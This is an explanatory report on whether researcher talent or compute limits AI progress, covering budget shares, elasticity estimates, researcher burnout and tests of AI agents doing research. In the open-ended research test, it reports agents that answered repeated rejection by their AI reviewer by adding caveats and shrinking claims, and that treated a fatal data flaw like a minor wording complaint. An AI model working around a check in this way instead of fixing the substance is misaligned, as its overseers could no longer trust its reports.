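High pay also extends well beyond star researchers. City AM calculated from company accounts that Anthropic's British staff cost almost £560,000 each in 2024. At the end of June 2026, the shares covered by Anthropic's stock options were worth $98 billion more than the option holders would have to pay for them. Much of that gain came from the rise in Anthropic's share price after it granted the options. Their average exercise price was $2.89 a share, and in April the company had bought shares back at nearly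 $26. Anthropic did not have to offer $98 billion to attract these people, so their wealth greatly overstates the price of talent.

### How research budgets divide

How a company divides its research budget between staff and compute is better evidence about talent than any one person's pay. If the company gets as much research as it can for its money, the last dollar spent on staff must produce as much research as the last dollar spent on compute. Otherwise, it could get more research by moving money from one to the other.

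A laboratory that spends $25 million on researchers and $75 million on compute would pay $250,000 for 1% more researchers and $750,000 for 1% more compute. Since a dollar produces the same amount of research either way, the extra compute produces three times as much as the extra researchers. If 1% more of both inputs raises output by 1%, the added researchers account for 0.25 percentage points of the increase and the added compute for 0.75. So each input's share of spending is approximately the percentage by which output rises when the laboratory adds 1% more of that input.

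The relevant compute is what researchers use for their work, which is most of what laboratories spend on developing models. Epoch AI found that final training runs took less than 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, but this figure is partly guesswork. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on "training" and recorded $1 billion for "research", a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which raised the research figure to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final runs from the size and duration of the largest, for GPT-4.5, and the likely training compute of the others.

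The conclusion holds even if those estimates are far off. Epoch AI's high figures for GPT-4.5, 100,000 chips running for 165 days at $3 per chip per hour, give a cost of $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the total.

Public figures allow a rough comparison of staff and research compute at three companies. The figures for the two Chinese developers come from Epoch AI's reading of their stock-market filings. The Anthropic row combines TechRadar's figure for personnel costs with Tom's Hardware's estimate of compute for training, research and internal use.

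| Company and period | Staff | Research and development compute | Staff share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $48 million | $142 million | 25% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $72 million | $183 million | 28% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $3.1 billion | at least $5.9 billion | about 34% |

By the reasoning above, 10% more staff would raise research output at these companies by roughly 3%, and 10% more compute would raise it by roughly 7%. The true effect of more researchers is probably smaller, because the staff figures include people who do no research. However, Anthropic's accounts understate its staff costs, because they leave out some stock awards until the company's shares are publicly traded. These awards would have added $2.9 billion to its costs by the end of June. Even if all of that belonged to the first half of 2026, staff would have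 made up only about half of the combined spending on staff and compute.

If talent were clearly the binding constraint, staff would take a much larger share of the research budget. The laboratory in the earlier example, with ten times the compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, would spend 91% of its research budget on staff if it spent its money well, far more than any of the three companies spends.

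This reasoning assumes that companies can buy as much compute and hire as many researchers as they want at the going price, which is not quite true of either. Anthropic says that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", and it buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If it can't get chips when it wants them, another dollar spent on chips would produce more than another dollar spent on salaries, and the budget understates the importance of compute. The budget could also understate the importance of researchers who accept less pay because they believe in a company's mission, or who wouldn't join at any salary.

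The shares also don't show the effects of large changes or the importance of particular individuals. A laboratory might lose 1% of its staff with little effect, but losing the ten people with the best research taste could set it back a long way. Working out what happens when one input becomes much more plentiful than the other requires the elasticity of substitution.

### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other at frontier laboratories. They wanted to know whether a shortage of compute would stop AI systems from speeding up AI research, but the same number determines how much a shortage of human researchers matters. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024.

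Their method uses the same assumption about spending. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs uses more compute per researcher. With the standard formula for research output, the relationship is:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is average pay, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. A regression finds the value of σ that best fits the observations.

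The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. If the estimate is right, a laboratory that can't hire enough researchers can make up for the shortage with more chips.

Whitfill and Wu then considered an objection. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models keep growing. A laboratory with ten times the research compute can run no more of these near-frontier experiments than before if the frontier model is also ten times larger. They therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for, which adds a term to the equation:

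ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T

T is the compute used to train the company's models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, researchers and experiments work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses, so adding more of one without the other is useless.

The two answers differ because they use different prices. The price of each operation fell sharply relative to pay, and laboratories shifted their spending towards compute, as one would expect if compute and researchers are substitutes. But models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose relative to pay. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with people.

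### Why neither estimate settles the question

The main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's analysis is its figure for research compute. They had no yearly records of it, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's 2024 spending.

In the second regression, the fixed ratio puts nearly the same quantity on both sides. The left side is the logarithm of T/3 divided by the number of staff, and the right side includes the logarithm of T. A close fit is therefore almost guaranteed, and the regression explains 98% of the variation. The fixed ratio also means that every laboratory had enough compute for the same number of near-frontier experiments each year. The regression is supposed to measure how well people can replace those experiments, but the number of experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill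 and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason.

An elasticity of zero is also hard to reconcile with the hiring. If researchers and experiments work only in fixed proportions, and the number of experiments never changes, a laboratory has no reason to add staff. Yet Anthropic more than tripled its head count in one year of the period. The regression could still produce an estimate near zero because Whitfill and Wu did not constrain the coefficient on T, although their model requires it to equal 1 − σ.

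Epoch AI's later estimate conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's ratio. Epoch estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on the final training runs for its released models, which are the runs Whitfill and Wu's training figures describe. The two ratios differ by a factor of 27, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company counted as "training".

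If the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, neither estimate would be affected, because taking logarithms turns that factor into part of the constant. But the ratio seems to vary between companies and over time. Based on the shares that Denain and Wu found, other research and development compute cost about three times as much as final runs at MiniMax and seven times as much at Z.ai. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

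The first regression depends less on the ratio, but it attributes the whole rise in compute per employee to chip prices, which fell throughout the decade. Over the same years, investors put far more money into AI and laboratories became convinced that larger models would work better, so compute per employee would have risen even if prices had stayed the same. Attributing the whole rise to prices probably makes the inputs look more interchangeable than they are.

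Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different data and methods:

| Version | Elasticity with research compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local pay levels used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

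The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the first column differs in one important way. It calculates compute prices differently, and the elasticity of substitution falls below 1, which makes researchers and compute weak complements. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could easily be on either side of 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards is above 1 but has a standard error of 0.67.

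The staffing and pay figures are rough too. Whitfill and Wu could not separate researchers from other employees, so they assumed that researchers made up a constant share of staff. They had company accounts for DeepMind's pay up to 2023 but for OpenAI's only from 2016 to 2018, and filled in the rest from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Because they also treated all staff as equally skilled, even a precise estimate from such data would not show whether more chips could make up for the loss of a laboratory's best researchers.

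### Better ways to measure it

Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials, which would avoid most of these problems. A large laboratory could assign research teams at random to four groups. One would receive twice the compute, another twice the researchers, a third both and the last neither. After six months, assessors who didn't know which group each team was in would measure the results, for example by how much less compute was needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

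If doubling both inputs doubles output, the effects of doubling each one alone determine the elasticity of substitution between them. If the two inputs matter equally at the start, doubling either one raises output by 33% with an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% with an elasticity of 2. Research results vary so much between teams that a trial would need a great many teams to detect this difference. A trial that cut compute by 90% would need fewer, because a team would keep 18% of its output with an elasticity of 0.5 and 43% with an elasticity of 2.

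Few laboratories would agree to such a trial, and six months may be too short for a team to learn to work with fewer chips, so the trial could understate how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other over several years.

A survey of research managers would be cheaper. It could ask how many chips they would accept in exchange for losing one researcher, first with their present resources and then with ten times as many chips. If a manager's first answer is 100, a second answer of 1,000 implies an elasticity of substitution of 1. An answer of 10,000 implies 0.5, because researchers have become much more valuable as chips became plentiful, and an answer of about 300 implies 2. Asking managers whether they need people or chips more would reveal little about substitution, because the answer depends on what they already have.

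Managers might answer such hypothetical questions badly, but those at OpenAI could draw on experience. The company's computing power per employee roughly tripled between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so they could compare the trade they would have accepted before the increase with the one they would accept after it.

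## Reports and surveys of overwork among AI researchers

A laboratory can hire thousands of people and still lose research output if its best researchers are too exhausted to think clearly. Staffing records don't show this, because an exhausted employee counts the same as a rested one. The available evidence comes from interviews, essays, resignation statements and surveys, and most of it is about a few individuals or people in related professions.

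### What burnout means

The World Health Organization (WHO) describes burnout as the result of chronic, badly managed stress at work. Its three parts are exhaustion, detachment from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness. The WHO classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. Researchers often measure it with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire that scores the three parts separately. An AI researcher who is worn out after a launch but still cares about the work and does it well would score high only on exhaustion.

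Long hours can contribute to burnout, but they aren't proof of it. Some people work 80 hours a week for a while without becoming detached or ineffective, and others burn out working 40 hours under a bad manager. Resignations aren't proof either, because people leave for many reasons.

### Working hours at AI companies

Some AI start-ups in California now expect employees to work a "996" schedule, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, according to *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China’s outlawed* (Nolan, 2025). Chinese technology companies made this 72-hour week famous before the Chinese authorities ruled it illegal in 2021. *The Pulse #142* (Orosz, 2025) describes several AI start-ups with similar demands, including Cognition, which makes an AI programming tool.

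In an October 2025 article reprinted by Mint, The Wall Street Journal reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest laboratories regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. PYMNTS's summary of the article, *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, makes these hours sound like ordinary practice. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) is more careful and says such hours appear limited to a small group of highly paid experts.

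The BBC interviewed current and former employees in 2026. A Swedish summary in Dagens PS, *AI skulle ge fyradagarsvecka*, includes the hours they reported. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC's requests for comment, according to TechSpot.

| Who | Reported hours a week | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top researchers and executives at the biggest laboratories | 80 to 100, regularly | Mint |
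| A former technical employee of OpenAI | at least 70 | Dagens PS |
| The same person at another AI company, outside busy periods | 50 to 60 | Dagens PS |
| Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in the weeks before a launch | sometimes over 90 | Dagens PS |
| Staff at Cognition | over 80 expected | Orosz |

These figures are people's own estimates or employers' expectations. Studies comparing such estimates with time diaries have found that people who report very long weeks tend to overstate their hours.

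Spending records from Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards, avoid that problem. Ramp compared purchases in January to August 2025 with the same months of 2024. According to Interview Query's *San Francisco Tech Workers Just Lost Their Weekends, Ramp Data Shows*, Saturday spending on restaurants and takeaways jumped in San Francisco and nowhere else. That suggests more weekend work in the city where many AI companies are based, but it doesn't show how long anyone worked or how many of the diners were AI researchers.

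Together, these reports make it likely that some leading researchers work 70 hours or more for long periods. They don't show how many do.

### What departing researchers have said

Hieu Pham left OpenAI in February 2026 after just over seven months, having previously worked at xAI and Google DeepMind. In a public post quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘I am burnt out’*, he said he was leaving because of burnout from intensive work and would take a break from frontier laboratories. Lilian Weng told colleagues at Thinking Machines that she could no longer keep up with the pace of a start-up. She had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, according to IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article.

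Other researchers have given reasons for leaving that are unrelated to exhaustion. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months because the next generation of models frightened him. His account appears in 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former laboratory employees. Some of the eight objected to military work, and some thought they could study job losses better from outside. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that David Robinson left OpenAI over its attitude to risk and that the company dismissed three safety researchers. A count of departures would include all these people as well as Pham, and would miss burnt-out researchers who stayed.

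### How exhaustion affects the research

Nathan Lambert, who works on Ai2's Olmo models, says in *Burning out* (Interconnects, 2025) that the deeper he gets into burnout, the worse he becomes at writing and at spotting technical dead ends. He thinks overwork pushes people towards narrower and less creative approaches, and compares research with his years as a competitive rower, when rest was part of the training.

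Lambert also explains why the work has become harder. Around the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, post-training had two or three separate stages, and one or two people could manage it. It now needs several teams, which train many versions of a model, merge some of them and try to fit all their improvements into a few releases a year. The person leading the work has to keep much more in mind. Lambert sees as many promising improvements as he did a year earlier, but each takes more effort or more chips. He has come to think that people limit AI companies more than money does.

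Part of this concerns the difficulty of the work, which would require more people even if everyone were well rested. His description of his own judgement is more direct evidence about burnout, but he is one person and can't compare his decisions with those he would have made after a long holiday.

*AI Fatigue*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, attributes researchers' fatigue to the effort of keeping up with the field. Researchers posted more than 6,000 AI papers online in December 2024, and someone who read for four hours a day would have got through about 8% of them. Based on conversations with colleagues, the article says many people now spend more time absorbing new developments than advancing their own work. Nobody needs to read every paper, so the number of papers alone is weak evidence of lost research time.

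### Surveys of neighbouring groups

The most recent large survey, *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026), covers technology workers in general. In it, 55.7% of respondents said they were "moderately", "very" or "completely" burned out, up from 44.7% in 2025. More than half of this group chose "moderately", and only 26.2% of all respondents chose "very" or "completely".

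A single question of this kind can't separate exhaustion from cynicism or poor performance. In the same survey, 42.6% of respondents enjoyed their work "very much" or "extremely", which suggests that many of those who felt burned out had not become detached from it. The survey comes from a newsletter about product development and careers, so the newsletter's readers are probably over-represented, and different people may have answered each year. The survey's "researchers", who were among the most anxious groups, appear to be customer researchers, not AI scientists.

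Frontier researchers also face different pressures from the survey's respondents. The most common worry, chosen by 51% of respondents, was having to do more for the same pay. That is unlikely to be the main complaint of people with fortunes in company shares. Manager quality was the strongest predictor of burnout, so a laboratory could have more or less burnout than its hours suggest.

Doctoral students do work that is closer to AI research, and many later join laboratories. In a 2017 study, Katia Levecque and colleagues surveyed 3,659 doctoral students in Flanders, using a standard list of 12 questions about recent symptoms such as constant strain or sleep lost to worry. About 32% reported at least four symptoms, the level the study treated as a risk of depression or another common psychiatric disorder. In a survey of academic researchers that the British charity Wellcome published in 2020,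 34% of more than 4,000 respondents said they had sought professional help for depression or anxiety during their careers.

Both surveys measured distress, not burnout. Doctoral students and academics also tend to have low pay and insecure jobs, and a student may depend heavily on one supervisor. Laboratory staff have fewer of these problems but often work under more time pressure. None of the three surveys sampled staff at frontier laboratories, so none gives a burnout rate for that group.

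### Measured effects of long hours on output

The best-known measurements of how long hours affect output come from British munitions factories in the First World War. Government investigators recorded the hours and output of workers, most of them women, whose schedules changed with the army's needs. The economist John Pencavel reanalysed these records in 2014 and found that output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week, and more slowly after that. Workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56, so their average output per hour was about 20% lower in the longer week. For the same number of weekly hours, they also produced less when they worked on Sundays.

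If AI research followed the same curve, a researcher on a 996 schedule would produce almost nothing extra in the last 16 hours of the week. But research output is harder to count than a factory's shells. Pencavel also compared weekly hours with weekly output, so his figures measure fatigue more than the effects of several years of strain.

Medicine is closer to research in the kind of thinking it requires. In a trial published in 2004, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues randomly assigned junior doctors in intensive care to one of two schedules. The traditional one had shifts of 24 hours or more and about 80 hours a week, while the other had shifts of at most 16 hours and just over 60 hours a week. The doctors made serious errors 36% more often on the traditional schedule. The trial shortened both the shifts and the week, so it can't show how much of the difference came from weekly hours.

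A larger trial in 2016 covered 117 American training programmes for surgeons. Some programmes could use longer shifts than usual, but all kept a weekly limit of 80 hours. Patients died or had serious complications at similar rates in both groups of programmes. One possible reason is that other members of a surgical team catch many of the mistakes its most tired member makes. An AI laboratory may get similar protection when several people review a large experiment before it starts.

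Long hours may also do less harm to a laboratory that is copying a known method than to one that needs a new idea. Lambert says much of the work of catching up with the best models is long effort to reproduce something known to work. Someone can usefully watch a training run at midnight and restart it after a fault, especially when thousands of expensive chips would otherwise sit idle. But a tired person choosing a new research direction can spend weeks on the wrong one.

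### Could burnout slow the whole field?

Burnout would most plausibly slow AI progress by worsening researchers' judgement. Lambert's account and the 2004 trial both support this, although neither measured AI research output. Laboratories spend more on research compute than on staff, so a tired researcher who backs a bad idea could waste more money on chips than on salaries.

A laboratory also loses know-how when an experienced researcher leaves. Other sciences provide good evidence of this. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied the collaborators of 112 leading life scientists who died unexpectedly. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Burnout may do less damage than a death, because a burnt-out researcher may come back or join another laboratory. But AI companies keep many methods secret, so a successor can't learn them from published papers.

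The evidence that overwork keeps people out of the field is weaker. Segal and Rachitsky found that 53% of technology workers would discourage a newcomer from going into their own job. Orosz points out that very long hours exclude candidates who have family duties or live far from the office. But OpenAI and Anthropic have kept growing quickly.

Given that growth, burnout is probably not reducing the number of people at the frontier. But new employees can replace lost hours more easily than lost judgement, and they need time from experienced staff who may already be overworked.

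When several companies pursue the same improvement, one team's exhaustion also delays the technology less than it delays that company. Orosz gives the example of Magic, a start-up that claimed in 2024 that its model could take in 100 million tokens at once. A year later, Magic had not released the model to the public, but Google and Anthropic had models that could take in one or two million. Duplicated work offers less protection if the same pressure exhausts researchers at every leading company at once.

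So far, there is evidence that AI tools can add to the strain, though they could relieve it by taking over some of the work. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect it was supposed* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, that workers who use AI take on more tasks and risk burnout. The researchers followed hundreds of employees at an American technology company for eight months, according to Dagens PS. With AI, people worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread over more of the day, and they also had to check the AI's answers. The tools may still speed up research even if they don't make the people using them less tired.

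The effect of overwork also depends on how long it lasts. Orosz says founders justify extreme hours as a sprint of a few months towards artificial general intelligence, after which the winner would dominate the industry. A company that believes this may accept that its staff will be exhausted later if they work faster now, so long hours could speed up AI progress for a time. By October 2026, reports of such schedules went back more than a year. A laboratory would have to follow the same researchers for several years, and compare the quality of their decisions as well as their hours, to find out whether any early gains had turned into losses.

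## Tests of AI systems as a substitute for researchers

A laboratory that can't hire enough researchers, or whose researchers are burned out, may be able to give part of their work to AI systems. How much this eases the shortage depends on which part the systems take over. Writing code and running experiments take up much of a researcher's week, but someone also has to choose the question and judge whether the answer is good enough. The best-controlled tests cover only programming, and most figures for research as a whole come from the laboratories themselves.

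### Randomised trials with programmers

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Otherwise, they would have used it mostly where they expected it to help, which would have made the comparison unfair.

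The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The models they used are long out of date, but their misjudgment still matters because many newer claims depend on people's impressions.

A larger trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results alongside the earlier one:

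| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 of the same programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer ranges include zero, but the true gain was probably larger than these estimates. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off. Time was also harder to measure, because some programmers now started an AI agent, which works through a task by itself, and did something else while it ran.

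This problem gets worse as the tools improve, since the people who benefit most are the least willing to work without them. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials that assign each person, rather than each task, to the AI or no-AI group. Even a perfect trial of this kind would provide little evidence about research taste, because the participants were maintaining software, usually with a clear goal.

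### Research problems with an automatic score

Some AI research also has a clear goal, such as training a model to a fixed quality in less time. A computer can score every attempt, so an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list several recent cases in which agents beat a human baseline on such problems. In one, the company Prime Intellect had agents search for faster ways to train a small language model, and the agents beat its human baseline.

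In another test, Wen and colleagues gave a group of agents a problem from safety research. The agents had to train a strong model using only guidance from a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was the strong model's performance after training, and in a limited comparison the agents scored higher than human researchers.

The Decoder describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude made a piece of training code run 52 times as fast. A person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The comparison suggests that AI can save skilled engineers many hours on this kind of work, though it doesn't show how far a person could get with more time.

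Agents can therefore already replace some research labour, including work that used to need experts. But in all three cases, people had chosen a problem worth solving and found a way to score the answer.

### Open-ended research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research without using an automatic score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, but not the papers themselves. The findings were not yet public, so the agents could not have learned them in training or looked them up. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

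One question was about the personas, or characters, that language models can adopt, and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the nature of the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate funds for chips. It could also start other agents to help.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the experiments badly chosen, the conclusions unsupported and the writing almost impossible to follow.

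The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. Before the test, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and the original authors said they resembled their own early approaches. The problems began when the agents first tested those ideas. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small experiments with artificial data. It spent the remaining 110 hours or so on a paper arguing that no detector of this kind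 could work. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They treated a fatal flaw in the data much like a minor complaint about wording, and neither started again with a new approach.

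These results suggest that research taste consists of several skills and that AI systems have some of them. The agents could propose sensible hypotheses and list the weaknesses of a draft, but they were poor at deciding how much evidence is enough to rule out an idea, which weakness mattered most and when to start again. A human supervisor could have made those decisions in a few short conversations, so agents that fail alone may still save an experienced researcher a lot of work.

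AI reviewers might also help train the missing skills, because reinforcement learning needs only a reliable judge. But both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although that agent ran out of money after about two days instead of leaving it unspent. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

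It is also unclear how much frontier laboratories depend on this kind of research. If most progress comes from improving measurable scores, agents could speed it up a lot without writing an acceptable paper. Past efficiency gains are mixed evidence. Two big ideas account for most of the estimated improvement, but developers also gained from better filtering and tuning, which a computer can score.

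### How laboratories measure automation

Laboratories can observe how their own researchers use AI, but they choose what to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its research and development Claude carries out. The Chinese report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) explains how the company built it. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work logs, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated how far AI had automated it.

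The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. Raj defines the two levels that matter most here in *AI is now building AI*. At AL3, Claude "collaborates" by doing large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4, Claude "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. The measured rise depends on Claude's ratings of its own use, and the index measures how people and AI divide the work, not how fast it goes.

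The difference affects how much faster research could go. If the 26% referred to researchers' time and those tasks no longer took any of it, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the unchanged parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Anthropic's researchers also get help with most of the remaining work, so the true gain could be larger.

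OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices.

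The agents still needed a lot of help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Interventions ranged from a brief correction to rescuing a failing task, so this figure doesn't show how much time the agents saved. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

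Other figures from OpenAI are better evidence that AI has relieved a shortage of help from colleagues. Researchers used to wait for this help when they had problems with faulty experiments and internal software. They now post fewer requests in one of the main help channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that these requests have moved to. One team has stopped holding its help sessions. Researchers are also running more experiments each, though the company's computing power has grown as well.

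Measuring the amount of code gives more impressive but less reliable results. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of each Anthropic researcher. He assumed that code was as good, line for line, as before 2025 and no more verbose, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to make each change to OpenAI's public Codex software. By their estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' days produced more than 24 hours' worth of unaided work.

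### Whether progress has sped up

A direct test is whether models improve faster once researchers have better AI. Anthropic let METR examine internal data from August to October 2026, including the scores of unreleased models. According to Infobae's Spanish-language summary, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

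Anthropic's own estimates had risen quickly over the previous weeks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7 times. METR's number was higher partly because it included newer, unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists results from other ways of analysing the same scores.

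| Estimate for Anthropic | Speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Each employee's output, from informal staff polls | up to 12 times | Infobae |
| Growth in model scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Infobae |
| The same, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |
| The same, with other laboratories' models included | 1.4 times | Lorica |

METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence, because employees answered quickly and one person's output is not the whole company's. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised its use of a staff survey, partly because of the small sample and the wording of the questions. Self-reports were also unreliable in the 2025 trial, where programmers wrongly believed that AI had made them faster.

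If the pace did double and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Extra research labour would have done little if training compute had been what limited progress, so the gain suggests that a shortage of research labour, of the kind AI can supply, had been slowing Anthropic down.

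There are several reasons to be cautious. The scores may overstate the improvement in harder work because they come mainly from tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic's rapid hiring may also have contributed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR separated AI's contribution from other factors.

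METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

Most of the acceleration in AI development came from people using AI as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarising METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

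### The work that still needs people

When agents produce more, people have more to check. At Anthropic, reviewing code has replaced writing it as the slow step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. According to a later company report covered in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, by August 2026 agents were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them, but spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive AI sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

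The 80% suggests that starting more agents would help less than having more people who can direct them well. One engineer described the job as facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. The figure doesn't mean that four fifths of the possible output was lost, because an idle agent costs little and some of the sessions were probably open while their owners slept or sat in meetings.

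Anthropic's hiring has changed in the same direction. NDTV reports that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of its new technical staff. About a third of its machine learning team managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI, although the company's technical hiring grew overall. Hiring managers now value autonomy and judgement more than specific technical expertise.

This fits the results of the research tests. Agents are relieving the shortage of people who can write code, repair experiments and improve a known score. People who can choose a promising question, recognise a fatal flaw and decide when to abandon a project are still scarce, and they are worth more when agents can carry out their decisions quickly. Many learned that judgement by doing the routine work agents are now taking over. If laboratories keep hiring fewer juniors, they could have fewer experienced researchers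 in a few years, unless AI systems have learned to make those decisions by then.

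## Surveys asking researchers what holds them back

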